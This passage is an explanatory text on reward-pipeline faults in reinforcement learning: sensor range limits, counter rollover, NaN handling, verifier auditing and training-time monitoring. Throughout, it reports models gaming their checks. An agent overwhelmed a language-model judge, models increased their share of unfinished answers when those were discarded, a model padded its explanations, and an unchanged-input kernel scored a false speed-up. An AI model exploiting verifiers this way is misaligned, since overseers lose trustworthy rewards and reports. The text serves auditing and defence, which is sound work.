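In the last case, the judge is a language model. *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on simulated phone apps, which they use to send messages, arrange meetings and order cabs. The verifier checks items such as an email's ID for an exact match, and uses a language model to judge free text. An agent reportedly got false passes by writing strings so complex that they overwhelmed the judge.

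"Overwhelmed" suggests a limit, and a language model can read only a certain amount of text at a time. If the agent's text had exceeded that amount and the software had silently cut off the part that showed the mistake, this would be a range exploit. But if the whole text fitted and the judge misunderstood it, the agent passed no limit that anyone could have stated in advance. The second explanation fits the description better, since the strings were complex and not simply long.

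Language-model judges make many mistakes even on inputs well within their reading limit. Froger and colleagues tested a judge on 450 runs that people had labelled, and only 53% of the runs it accepted on its own were correct. With the full verifier, which adds exact comparisons and checks against hacking, 99% of accepted runs were correct.

Some errors grow gradually, and we can't classify them under the definition until someone chooses a limit. Sims's swimmers, for example, exploited errors that grew with speed, and the carbon formula may have become unreliable well before the distance between atoms reached zero. A creature that gains reward by exceeding a certain speed is using a range exploit if the designer declared in advance that the simulation is valid only below that speed. Otherwise, it is exploiting an inaccurate model.

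## What should a reward pipeline do with an out-of-range reading?

Designers often can't stop a quantity from passing an instrument's limit, but they can attach a warning to the reading when it does. Chemical plants and similar industries have a standard way of doing this.

### A current that means "fault"

Many industrial sensors report their measurements as an electric current. The sensor manufacturer Baumer (2020) gives the example of a pressure sensor with a range of 0 to 400 millibars. If the sensor used a scale of 0 to 20 milliamperes (mA), zero pressure would mean no current, and so would a broken wire. On the more common scale of 4 to 20 mA, zero pressure gives 4 mA, so a current of zero can only mean a fault:

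current = 4 + 16 × pressure / 400

NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries, extends this idea in its recommendation NE 43, which aims to standardise the current that signals a failure (NAMUR, *NE 43 has been revised*, 2021). The table combines the limits in Beckhoff's *NAMUR basic information* with Baumer's pressure sensor.

| Current | Meaning | Pressure |
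|---|---|---|
| 3.6 mA or less | Fault | None |
| Between 3.6 and 3.8 mA | Unused margin | None |
| 3.8 to 20.5 mA | Measurement | −5 to 412.5 millibars |
| Between 20.5 and 21 mA | Unused margin | None |
| 21 mA or more | Fault | None |

The measuring band extends slightly beyond the nominal range, so a pressure of 405 millibars still counts as a measurement. The margins keep a small error in the current from causing a measurement to be read as a fault, or a fault as a measurement. Vaisala's *Default mA output value* describes an instrument that can switch its output to 3.0 or 22 mA when, for example, it has no sample to measure.

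NE 43 works only if the sensor detects the fault. If the pressure rises to 600 millibars and the sensor stops at 20.5 mA, the receiver will record 412.5 millibars as a valid reading. The sanding robot's force sensor also has the broken-wire problem, because a broken wire reads as 0 volts, which means 0 newtons.

A similar convention appears in *iCoder-27B* (2026), which describes how an AI agent developed a model for writing GPU kernels and designing hardware. Valid rewards lie between 0 and 1, and a reward of −1 means the verifier could not reach a verdict. The training code has to handle −1 separately, because treating it as an ordinary reward would penalise the model. A separate validity flag avoids that mistake, but a programmer can lose the flag by copying only the value.

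### Four readings in one pipeline

Suppose the sanding robot's penalty depends on the average force during each pass over the table. The sensor reports a count from 0 to 255, where 255 means 100 newtons or more. A program adds the counts in a 16-bit total, which can hold at most 65,535, and divides by the number of readings. The following pseudocode assumes floating-point division, so 0/0 gives NaN.

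```
MAX_COUNT = 254       # 255 can mean any force from 100 N up
MAX_READINGS = 257    # 257 * 255 = 65,535, the most the total can hold

function average_force(counts):
    log(counts)
    n = length(counts)
    total = sum_in_16_bits(counts)
    force = total / n * 100 / 255     # newtons
    valid = (is_finite(force)
             and n <= MAX_READINGS
             and largest(counts) <= MAX_COUNT)
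    return force, valid

function reward(sanding_points, force, valid):
    if valid:
        return sanding_points - 0.2 * force
    else:
        return response_to_invalid_reading()
```

The table compares this pipeline with a simple check that rejects any force above 100 newtons.

| Pass | True force | Counts | Reported force | Simple check | Pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 60 N | 250 readings of 153 | 60 N | Accepts | Valid |
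| Clipped | 400 N | 250 readings of 255 | 100 N | Accepts | Invalid |
| Rolled over | 60 N | 500 readings of 153 | 8.6 N | Accepts | Invalid |
| No readings | Unknown | None | NaN | Accepts | Invalid |

The simple check rejects only readings above 100, so it accepts a reading clipped to 100. A declared range therefore has to exclude the instrument's end value unless that value has only one meaning. The pipeline tests the individual counts because an average can hide clipping. If the robot presses with 400 newtons for half the pass and 20 for the other half, a sensor that clips at 100 newtons gives an average of 60 instead of 210.

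The force of 8.6 newtons looks ordinary even though it comes from a total that rolled over, so the pipeline limits the number of readings to what the total can hold without overflowing. Without this limit, the robot could reduce its penalty from 12 points to 1.7 by making the pass twice as long.

The pipeline should check that a value is finite before it makes any comparisons, clips the value or caps the reward, because clipping or capping could turn an infinity or a NaN into an ordinary number. It should use each comparison as a condition for accepting the value, so that a NaN fails.

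A declaration should also include the unit. If someone replaces the sensor with one that reports in kilonewtons, a force of 400 newtons arrives as 0.4 and passes a check for values between 0 and 100. Physics sets some limits, such as the shortest possible running time of a GPU kernel.

The program logs the counts before it does anything else. If it logged only the reward, nobody could later tell a 400-newton reading clipped to 100 from a real reading of 100, or recalculate the rewards after correcting a limit.

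### What the libraries check

Stable-Baselines3's VecCheckNan wrapper checks an environment's actions, observations and rewards for NaNs and infinities. Stable-Baselines3 recommends it for finding when and where an invalid value arose, and the error message includes the last action. By default, however, the wrapper issues one warning and then stops checking, as Stable-Baselines3's *Source code for stable_baselines3.common.vec_env.vec_check_nan* shows. An option makes it raise an error instead, which normally stops the run.

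VecCheckNan has no setting for a declared range or a validity flag. Of the three faulty passes above, it would catch only the one with no readings.

Gymnasium, a standard interface between environments and training programs, has a function that tries a few random actions before training starts. The function checks that observations lie within the limits the designer declared and warns if one of those limits is infinite, but it has no equivalent limits for the reward. A separate wrapper checks an environment during use, but only on the first reset, the first step and the first rendering. Neither would detect a counter that first rolls over at step 50,000.

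Language model training with TRL comes closer to the pipeline above, since a reward function can return None for an invalid reading and log the raw reading in an extra column. The designer still has to write the tests for invalid readings. If there is only one reward function, the designer should also check what happens when it returns None, because the sum of no rewards is normally zero.

### Zero, the worst reward, discarding or stopping

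Once the pipeline has marked a reading as invalid, the training program can give a reward of zero or the worst reward, discard the episode, or stop the run. Zero is not a neutral reward when it is the best possible score, as with the kiln. Gou and Lu (2026), in *Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment–Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning*, replaced every reward with zero in simulated tasks that included balancing a pendulum and pushing an object with a robot arm. In both tasks, zero was the best possible total. The training logs therefore showed perfect scores, while the policies' true scores were between −1,196 and −1,639 on the pendulum and between −99 and −129 with the arm.

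To compare the four responses, suppose that the sanding robot gets 1 point for a smooth table and loses 1 point for a scratched one. It scratches 20 tables out of 100, and detects each scratch before it finishes the table. One version always finishes the table. Another presses down hard after a scratch until the force sensor saturates, which makes the reading invalid. The table below shows the average reward of each version under each response.

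| Response to an invalid reading | Always finishes | Saturates the sensor after a scratch |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Worst valid reward (−1) | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Lower than any valid reward (−2) | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Discard the episode | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Stop the run | 0.6 | No average, because the run stops at the first scratch |

Discarding out-of-range readings gives the destructive robot a perfect average, since only its smooth tables count. Assigning them the worst valid reward removes that advantage but gives the robot no incentive to avoid saturating the sensor. An out-of-range reading therefore needs to score lower than a failure measured within range. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) uses this ordering to train a model to repair software. A repair that fails its tests scores 0, while a crash, a timeout or a missing repair scores −0.2.

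The penalty also has to offset any losses the learner avoids by ending the episode early. If the robot loses 1 point per step until it finishes, and an invalid reading ends the episode with a penalty of 10, a robot with 50 steps left loses 40 fewer points by saturating the sensor.

### How discarding can reward a learner

A learner can benefit when the pipeline discards out-of-range readings, even if nobody compares averages. Suppose GRPO compares ten attempts at the same task. Eight produce smooth tables, one produces a finished but scratched table, and in one the robot saturates the sensor after a scratch.

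| Attempt | Advantage if the invalid reading scores −1 | Advantage if the trainer discards it |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth table | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| Scratched table | −2 | −2.83 |
| Saturated sensor | −2 | 0 |

If the pipeline discards out-of-range readings, training strongly discourages finishing a scratched table but does not discourage saturating the sensor. A robot that has just scratched a table will therefore become more likely to press down hard.

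Something similar happened in training for mathematics. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes models that had to answer within a fixed length. At the start of one run, about 40% of answers were cut off at this limit before the verifier could find a final answer. Scoring these answers as 0 seemed unfair, because some might have been correct if finished, so the researchers tried leaving them out of both the group comparison and the update. Accuracy among finished answers rose, but the share of unfinished ones increased steadily and overall accuracy fell. The researchers thought this looked like "a form of reward hacking".

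The two results are compatible because an unfinished answer counts as wrong in the overall figure:

overall accuracy = share finished × accuracy of finished answers

If the share finished falls from 60% to 45% while the accuracy of finished answers rises from 50% to 60%, overall accuracy falls from 30% to 27%. The Skywork researchers also tested the models with a limit about four times as long, and discarding had not made them more accurate there either. They kept the score of 0. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) likewise found that leaving out more of the over-long answers made answers grow faster towards the limit. Its method leaves out only the over-long answers that meet other conditions, such as not repeating themselves, and training was more stable than when all or none were left out.

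Discarding readings can also leave too little data to train on. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a run in which many good answers hit the length limit, so discarding them removed most of each batch. Too few answers remained for a useful comparison, and the model stopped improving. The training loss did not show the cause. Raising the limit fixed the problem by letting the good answers finish.

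### Faults that the learner did not cause

Giving a learner the lowest reward is unfair if it did not cause the fault. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) reports that in about 16% of a sample of a coding model's early training attempts, the sandbox, the isolated computer where the model's code runs, failed at least once. In the worst cases, a single fault left the model with empty observations for about 40 steps. Penalising the model for such failures would teach it to avoid whatever tasks the sandbox handles badly.

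Discarding is more defensible here. *ClawGym II* (2026) discards attempts with explicit sandbox failures, such as a failure to start. *iCoder-27B* retries the verifier and, if that fails, excludes the attempt from the group's mean and standard deviation and from the update. It also explains why the trainer should not replace a missing reward with the group's mean. Suppose a group has two rewards of 1, two of 0 and four missing. Ignoring the missing rewards gives advantages of 1 and −1. Replacing them with the mean, 0.5, shrinks the standard deviation, so the advantages grow to 1.41 and −1.41 without any new evidence.

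In *iCoder-27B*, some test programs stopped before completing their checks, and an early version of the verifier rewarded the model because no failure had appeared. The corrected verifier gives full marks only after an explicit pass.

It is hard to tell whether the model or the server caused a fault. The model trained in *Explore More, Drift Less* can run any code, so it can cause the same crashes as a faulty server. If it writes an endless loop or uses up its own memory, it scores 0, but if the server classifies the crash as a server fault, the trainer drops the episode before calculating any advantages. The paper acknowledges that this classification can be wrong, which would make the model's results look too good, and that there is no known way to make it exact. The researchers did not record how many episodes they dropped, so the size of this effect is unknown.

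For most range faults, the safer assumption is that the learner caused them. The sanding robot saturates its sensor with its own arm, and even if a fault first happens by chance, the robot may learn to repeat it. Discarding the reading makes sense when the learner's actions could not have caused the fault, as with a power cut in another building.

Stopping the run gives the learner no reward to exploit, but it can interrupt training often. If one attempt in 10,000 produces an invalid reading by chance, a run of 200,000 attempts would stop about 20 times. *iCoder-27B* stops only when too many attempts lack a verdict. An immediate stop is better for errors that should never happen, such as a division by zero in the scoring code, because every later reward from the same code is suspect.

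### Real extremes and the ozone hole

A range check can reject accurate readings of something new. The usual example is the ozone hole over Antarctica, which British scientists reported in May 1985. A NASA satellite had been measuring ozone since 1978. In the popular version of the story, NASA missed the hole because its software threw away the unusually low values.

Richard McPeters, then head of NASA's Ozone Processing Team, disputed this in a letter printed in *Robustness of Statistical Gossip and the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (1990). The software marked values below 180 Dobson units (a measure of the total ozone overhead) as possible errors but did not delete them. Nobody had reliably measured such a low value before 1983. When the team processed the October 1983 data in July 1984, it noticed a sudden increase in marked values.

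The team then compared the satellite's values with the only ground measurements it had, from the South Pole. The ground readings were about 300 units, while the satellite's were below 180. But the South Pole station had measured at the wrong wavelengths, so its readings were false. McPeters blames this coincidence for most of the delay. After more checks, the team decided that the satellite was right. In late 1984 it submitted a summary for a conference the following August, but the British paper appeared first. McPeters traces the popular version of the story to a colleague's mistaken answer on a television programme.

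The limit of 180 units also had a basis in the satellite's calibration. Gavin (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, explains that the calibration depended on standard ozone profiles, none of which included ozone levels that low. Readings below the limit were therefore less certain. NASA added low-ozone profiles to the calibration before publishing the long-term trend in 1986.

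Joseph Farman, who led the British work, remembered events differently. In an interview quoted in a reader's comment below Gavin's article, he said the software had marked about 70% of the October data but that nobody was looking at it. Neither man is a neutral witness, since Farman was not on the NASA team and McPeters was defending his own group. The conference summary supports McPeters on when the team knew, and both men agree that NASA kept the data.

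A reward pipeline should recheck any reading outside the trusted range and count how often such readings occur. If a search for new materials finds one that seems stronger than the testing machine can measure, the pipeline can withhold the reward, save the reading and repeat the test on a larger machine. Giving the worst reward immediately would push the search away from what might be its best result. Accepting the reading would be worse in a long automatic search, because the search would favour anything else that produced the same false reading.

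The trusted range should also be based on what the instrument can measure, not on the results the designer expects. Under NE 43, a reading of 405 millibars still counts as a measurement on a sensor with a nominal limit of 400.

### False readings inside the range

The South Pole's reading of 300 units was wrong, but a range check would have passed it because it looked normal. It also cast doubt on a correct satellite reading.

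Gou and Lu studied false readings that arise between the environment and the training program, which often run on separate machines. They introduced faults such as repeating an old value, rounding a value or swapping it with one from another environment. They point out that range and NaN checks would accept a repeated or rounded value. Testing whether the learning curve improved enough caught at most one run in ten, unless every value was wrong.

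Comparing two records worked much better. One program recorded what the environment sent and received at each step, another recorded what the trainer sent and received, and any difference between the two records revealed a fault. The comparison caught the fault in all 585 faulty runs where Gou and Lu used it, and it typically added about 3% to the training time on the pendulum task. They also advise never filling in a missing step.

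Most of the faults did little damage to the learner. Of 728 faulty runs that passed both tests of the learning curve, 723 produced policies that scored no more than three standard deviations below fault-free ones. But Gou and Lu chose the faults and applied them to the same values in every run, whatever the policy did. A fault that the learner can trigger when doing so raises its reward could do much more harm.

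Comparing records can't catch a fault in the instrument itself. When the force sensor saturates, both records show the same 100 newtons. A range check catches this reading, but neither method would catch a badly calibrated sensor that reported 40 newtons when the true force was 60. Finding that error requires a second sensor or a test with a known weight.

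## How can a training environment be audited for these faults?

An auditor can test a whole reward pipeline much as one would use a known weight to expose the badly calibrated force sensor. The auditor supplies a case whose correct score is known and compares that score with the one the pipeline returns. The simpler methods depend on a person to think of the right cases, while more resource-intensive ones use random numbers or an optimiser to find cases nobody thought of.

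### Reading the code

Reading the scoring code costs only time, and a few patterns are worth searching for:

- a comparison that lets a NaN through;
- a division, logarithm or square root whose input could be zero or negative;
- a conversion to a narrower number type;
- an error handler that returns a default score.

An auditor can also calculate how long each counter takes to reach its maximum. A 32-bit counter of milliseconds rolls over after 49.7 days of simulated time, so a ten-minute task will not reach the limit if the counter resets before each attempt. If nothing resets it and the simulator runs 1,000 times as fast as real time, the counter rolls over after 72 minutes of real time.

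Some limits, such as the highest force a sensor can report, don't appear in the code, so reviewers need the data sheets too. Reviewers also overlook faults. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a language model in 147 environments, during which the team made 305 fixes to 114 environment repositories. Many kinds of fault first turned up in the model's attempts, not in code review.

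### Testing at and just past each limit

Boundary-value testing, as Feldt describes it, tests values around the extremes and jumps in a program's input. For the one-byte counter of dropped boxes, the obvious values to test are 254, 255 and 256. A value well past the limit, such as 300, is also useful because it shows whether the counter clips or rolls over.

A formula can hide a limit. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested four programs that check answers to mathematics questions. One accepted any number within 0.01% of the reference answer. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer from 10,000 upwards, because 1 is 0.01% of 10,000. Overall, it accepted 16% of the off-by-one answers, a rate that could be mistaken for occasional random error.

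Xin also counted crashes separately from rejections. The same program returned no verdict on any of the 634 answers written as sets. An auditor who counted a crash as a rejection could conclude that the program never accepts a wrong set.

GPU kernels are usually tested on random numbers between 0 and 1. In *KernelBench-Verified*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a kernel that returned its input unchanged and earned a 374-fold speed-up. Its task was to replace negative numbers with zero, and the test had no negative numbers. Their hidden tests multiply the inputs by 3, 0.01 and −1, and multiplying by −1 exposes this fault. They chose the factor of 3 partly to reveal overflow, but it is a weak test for that. In 32-bit arithmetic, e^x overflows only when x exceeds about 88.7, and inputs between 0 and 1 reach at most 3 after scaling. They also drop any test on which the reference program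 itself returns a NaN or an infinity, so the hidden tests don't check whether a kernel handles those cases correctly.

Shah and Shrestha found that 868 kernels failed their NaN and infinity test. They also tested kernels with zeros, values near a million, values near a millionth, and numbers close to underflow. In all, 39.5% of the kernels failed at least one check that involves no tolerance. The stricter verifier rejected 1,487 kernels that the usual test accepted, and accepted 14 that the usual test rejected.

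A strict verifier can also be wrong, so one was tested on 19 deliberately broken kernels that it had to reject and a correct kernel that it had to accept. Any auditor can do the same by planting a NaN fault and checking that the tests catch it. Without this check, a clean result may only mean that the tests miss such faults.

These tests take computing time. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) tries extreme values and unseen sizes only on kernels that become the best in their run, and repeats the tests with 16 random seeds before submitting a kernel. This suits a search that keeps only its best result, but works less well for reinforcement learning, which also learns from rewarded attempts that never become the best.

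### Fuzzing and stricter verifiers

Fuzzing means running a program on many random or randomly altered inputs. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, 2026) compares methods that fuzz a trained agent to find situations in which it crashes. A reward auditor fuzzes the scoring code instead.

Random inputs are useful only if someone knows the correct score for each. Ray labels each generated answer as right or wrong and runs two verifiers on it, the one under test and a stricter one. Answers that only the verifier under test accepts point to its faults. Ray tried this on deliberately buggy verifiers for mathematics answers, tool calls (structured requests that a language model sends to another program) and short programs.

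| Verifier | Share of wrong answers accepted, buggy version | Same, stricter version | Trials that found an exploit within two queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics answers | 0.832 | 0 | 94 of 100 |
| Tool calls | 0.869 | 0 | 98 of 100 |
| Short programs | 0.557 | 0 | Not reported |

Every trial on the first two verifiers found an exploit within four queries, and usually within two, because those verifiers accepted most wrong answers. Random querying would usually take thousands of attempts to find a fault that only one answer in 10,000 triggers. Ray also put the bugs in on purpose, and the stricter verifiers' perfect record covers only the cases that the fuzzer generated.

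Ray then repaired the verifiers one step at a time. The mathematics verifier at first accepted 100 of 120 wrong answers because it took the first number in the text as the answer. Requiring a marked final answer cut the wrong answers accepted to 28, and a tighter numerical tolerance eliminated the rest.

That tolerance is the closest Ray's eleven classes of bug come to a range fault, but the same method would cover overflow, underflow and NaN with a few more inputs. The following would suit a verifier that compares numbers, on questions that require an exact answer:

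| Answer | Reference | Correct verdict | Fault it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| nan | 5 | Reject | A comparison that treats NaN as a pass |
| 1e999 | 5 | Reject | Overflow to infinity, with a tolerance that grows with the answer |
| 1e-400 | 0 | Reject | Underflow to zero |
| 0 | 0 | Accept | A relative error of 0/0 |
| 4294967301 | 5 | Reject | Rollover in a 32-bit integer |
| 9007199254740993 | 9007199254740992 | Reject | Rounding in the 64-bit floating-point format |
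| 10001 | 10000 | Reject | A tolerance that is too loose for large numbers |

Without the fourth row, a verifier that rejected everything would pass all the tests. To test a verifier that runs code, the auditor can submit a function that returns the same special values. To test a grader that measures speed, the auditor can replace the timer with one that reports zero or a negative time.

### Measuring a verifier's errors before training

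After listing a verifier's failures, a designer still needs to know how much harm they will do. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) propose a measure called selection error, the chance that a verifier prefers the worse of two answers of different quality. A tie counts as half an error. A perfect verifier scores 0, and a coin toss scores 0.5.

One task was designed so that a computer can calculate the true reward. A small program allows or blocks an AI agent's action according to ten features, such as the tool in use and the agent's past violations. There are only 124,416 combinations of features, so the computer can work out which features determined each decision. A language model has to explain the decision, and its true reward is high if it names those features and no others.

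Arunkumar and colleagues then degraded the exact verifier in seven ways. They measured each version on prepared explanations before any training, then trained a 4-billion-parameter model against it for 150 steps. The table shows some of the results. The true reward was 0.731 at the start. Where a cell has two numbers, they come from two training runs.

| What the verifier rewards | Selection error | True reward after training |
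|---|---|---|
| Exact true reward | 0 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| The right decision, whatever the explanation | 0.504 | 0.714 |
| Naming enough features to settle the decision | 0.208 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Naming the relevant features, with no penalty for extras | 0.132 | 0.692 |
| True reward, but misreading 5% of features at random | 0.043 | 0.821 |

The verifier in the third row can't detect padding. The model learned to name eight features where three were enough, and the verifier gave it 0.940 while the true reward fell to 0.667.

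The verifier that checked only the decision gave full marks almost immediately, because the model's decisions were already right. All the answers in a group then had the same reward, so 137 of the 150 steps produced no learning signal. This verifier had the worst selection error but did less damage than the padded explanations, because a model without a signal is not pushed towards anything. A designer therefore also needs a short trial run to see how often the reward saturates.

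Verifiers that overrated answers did 2.3 times as much damage as those that underrated them, when selection error and the share of useful steps were the same.

In ten further runs with other models and software, the verifier that rewarded padding always did some damage, but the amount was clearly beyond chance in only seven. It ranged from 0.017 to 0.096, compared with 0.218 in the original experiment, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why the damage was smaller. They tested seven verifiers, none of which had a range fault, on one narrow kind of task and with no model larger than 4 billion parameters.

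Selection error is easy to calculate for a range fault, though. The earlier table for the sanding robot lists forces of 25, 100, 225 and 400 newtons. These form six pairs, and the observed reward ranks five of the pairs in the wrong order, so the selection error is 0.83. Four different forces of 100 newtons or less would give a selection error of 0, because the measure can reveal a limit only if some of the test cases lie beyond it.

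### Using an optimiser as a tester

Feldt proposed in 2002 to use evolution deliberately to test software, after it had found the fault in his brake simulator by accident. Other researchers had already evolved test data, mostly to make every part of a program run. Feldt designed a workbench that evolves tests with new and unexpected results and shows them to the programmer, who decides whether the program behaved correctly. In *Deep Reinforcement Fuzzing* (2018), Böttinger, Godefroid and Singh trained a fuzzer by reinforcement learning and reported preliminary evidence that it could outperform random fuzzing.

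An auditor can run an optimiser that maximises only the reward, rather than novelty as in Feldt's workbench, and then inspect its highest-scoring solutions. This exposes the faults that raise the score, which are the ones that training would reinforce. When Ray ran two simple optimisers against the buggy mathematics verifier, they reached an average reward of about 0.97, but the stricter verifier accepted only 15% to 17% of their answers.

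The optimiser can also be a language model. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked Claude models to write wrong repairs that would pass the tests for 49 real software bugs. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the bugs, and the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on an average of 57.8% with the same tests. A search may therefore find no faults simply because the optimiser was too weak.

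Auditors also have to check what the search finds. When Rajan withheld the correct repair from Claude Sonnet 5.5, 31% of its passing "exploits" were in fact the correct repair. Fixing the tests is no easier. Of the new tests that a language model wrote to block the exploits, 61.9% also rejected the correct repair. In both cases, running the code was a more reliable check than asking another model.

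Sampling from the model before training it takes fewer resources. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, collected 16 solutions to each programming task from an untrained model and flagged those that passed the task's three or so original tests but failed about 100 extra ones. The flags were a good guide to which tasks would later give false rewards (rank correlation 0.80, where 1 is perfect).

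The false rewards did little harm in this case. They inflated the training reward by 8.37 percentage points, but models trained on the original tests scored only 0.20 points lower on new tasks than models trained on the extra tests. The main experiment trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for 400 steps, and its share of false passes did not grow.

*Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies by Gupta and Joshi (2026), concludes that the harm from verifier errors depends less on how often they occur than on whether the learner can find and reproduce them. Sixteen samples are a weak test of this, because an exploit that appears in 1% of answers has only a 15% chance of appearing in the sample, and one the model discovers late in training may not appear at all.

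### Monitoring during training

The audit has to continue during training because a learner can behave in ways that no earlier test covered. The raw readings are more informative than the rewards calculated from them.

A sudden jump in the average reward is the most obvious warning. Recording the median as well helps to explain the jump. If the median stays where it was, as with one false 1,000-fold speed-up among 100 kernels, the cause is probably a few enormous readings. An exploit can also grow without any jump, for example if a robot presses a little harder each day.

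Many identical scores can also signal a fault. Every one to three days, Zarov and colleagues checked for clusters of them. In one environment, the model had to write an interpreter, a program that runs other programs. Of 225 attempts, 53 scored exactly 28.74, which any interpreter could earn by printing "error" every time. They also examined the three highest-scoring attempts in each environment. They now expect programs that always pass, always fail or return nothing to score about zero.

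The interpreter's fault was not a range fault, but the same check would catch a force sensor that reports 255 more and more often. The check is less useful for pass-or-fail rewards, which always cluster at 0 and 1.

An audit should count invalid readings separately. A sensor that fails at random should fail at a steady rate. If 10 of the first 10,000 attempts gave an invalid reading and 60 of the latest 10,000 did, chance is a poor explanation for the increase, and the learner may be causing the failures. Zarov and colleagues checked every round for rewards that were NaN or infinite, but their list of fixes has no category for such rewards, so it is unclear whether they found any. Gupta and Joshi recommend publishing the rate of invalid responses along with a verifier's other error rates.

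These checks miss false readings that look ordinary. Detecting those requires comparing the reward with a separate judgment. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared training rewards with the verdicts of a stronger language model, GPT-4o. One verifier they had fine-tuned was more accurate than the original on a fixed set of answers. But during training, the learner found ways to fool it, and the rewards rose above what GPT-4o's verdicts supported.

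The second opinion has to cover enough answers to find false passes. Moya and colleagues tracked false passes using four answers to each of eight fixed questions. If the verifier accepts half of those 32 answers and 5% of accepted answers are wrong, a check has a 44% chance of including no false passes. They averaged the results of five training runs, which reduces this problem.

Planting faults in an environment can show whether a learner exploits the faults it finds. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) adds known weaknesses to its tasks so that software can flag every use of them. A designer could similarly add a counter that rolls over and log each rollover. If the learner ignores the planted fault, the environment may still contain others.

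### A full audit of a toy environment

Suppose the warehouse robot works a 600-second shift. It can carry a box carefully in 4 seconds, with a shock of 2 g, or fling it in 2 seconds, with a shock of 12 g that always damages the contents. The robot earns 1 point for each delivered box, damaged or not, and loses 2 points for each damaged box. It loses another 50 points if the average shock is above 8 g, but the shock sensor can't measure more than 8 g.

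```
function score(delivered, damaged, shocks):
    damaged_count = to_one_byte(damaged)
    points = delivered - 2 * damaged_count
    if average(shocks) > 8:
        points = points - 50
    return points
```

An auditor can find the one-byte counter by reading the code. The robot can damage up to 300 boxes in a shift, more than one byte can count, so the counter can roll over. The auditor may also notice that the average of an empty list of shocks is 0/0, a NaN, which does not trigger the penalty. The sensor's limit appears only on its data sheet.

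The boundary tests confirm all three faults. Shocks are gentle in the first two rows, and no boxes are damaged in the others.

| Test | Correct score | Score returned |
|---|---|---|
| 300 delivered, 255 damaged | −210 | −210 |
| 300 delivered, 256 damaged | −212 | 300 |
| 100 delivered, every shock 8 g | 100 | 100 |
| 100 delivered, every shock 8.1 g | 50 | 100 |
| 100 delivered, no shock readings | Invalid | 100 |

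The fourth test works only if the shock passes through the simulated sensor. If the auditor enters 8.1 directly into the scoring function, the function returns the correct score, 50, and the test misses the fault.

The auditor next fuzzes the environment by running 100,000 shifts in which the robot tosses a coin for each box. The auditor compares each score with that of a stricter program, which has a wider counter and reads the true shocks from the simulation. The scores differ in about one shift in 600, always because of the shock sensor. The counter never rolls over, because the robot flings only about 100 boxes per shift, and the chance that it flings 256 or more is less than one in 10^51.

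Finally, the auditor runs an optimiser that chooses how many boxes to fling.

| Boxes flung | Boxes carried | Score returned | Correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 200 | 50 | −150 | −200 |
| 256 | 22 | 278 | −284 |
| 300 | 0 | 212 | −350 |

An optimiser that starts at 0 flung boxes and changes the number by one at a time will stay at 0, because flinging the first few boxes lowers the score. An optimiser that tries numbers at random will probably do better. Any number from 256 to 300 beats the honest score of 150, and 20 random guesses have a 96% chance of including at least one number in that range.

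Widening the counter removes the exploit. The shock sensor still has a range fault, but the robot can't gain from it, because each flung box now lowers the score by about 1.5 points. If someone changed the scoring rule so that the penalty for a damaged box was only 0.4 points, flinging all 300 would score 180 instead of the correct 130, and would beat the 150 for careful work. The auditor should repair the sensor too, and repeat the tests whenever the rule changes.

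### What a clean result proves

Suppose that n independent random tests produce no failure. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

which falls to 5% when np is about 3. The auditor can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The tests have to be independent, and 1,000 small variations on one input are worth far fewer than 1,000 tests.

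Ten thousand clean tests put the failure rate below 0.03%. At that rate, a training run of 200,000 attempts could still hit the fault 60 times. The auditor would need about 600,000 clean tests to bring the expected number below one.

The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. In the warehouse, 100,000 random shifts without a rollover put its rate below 0.003%. That limit holds for a robot that tosses a coin for each box, but it does not protect against an optimiser that needs about 20 guesses to find the rollover. Training changes how the robot chooses, so the auditor has to repeat the tests with the trained robot's choices. A single test will reveal the rollover if that robot has learned to fling 256 boxes in every shift.
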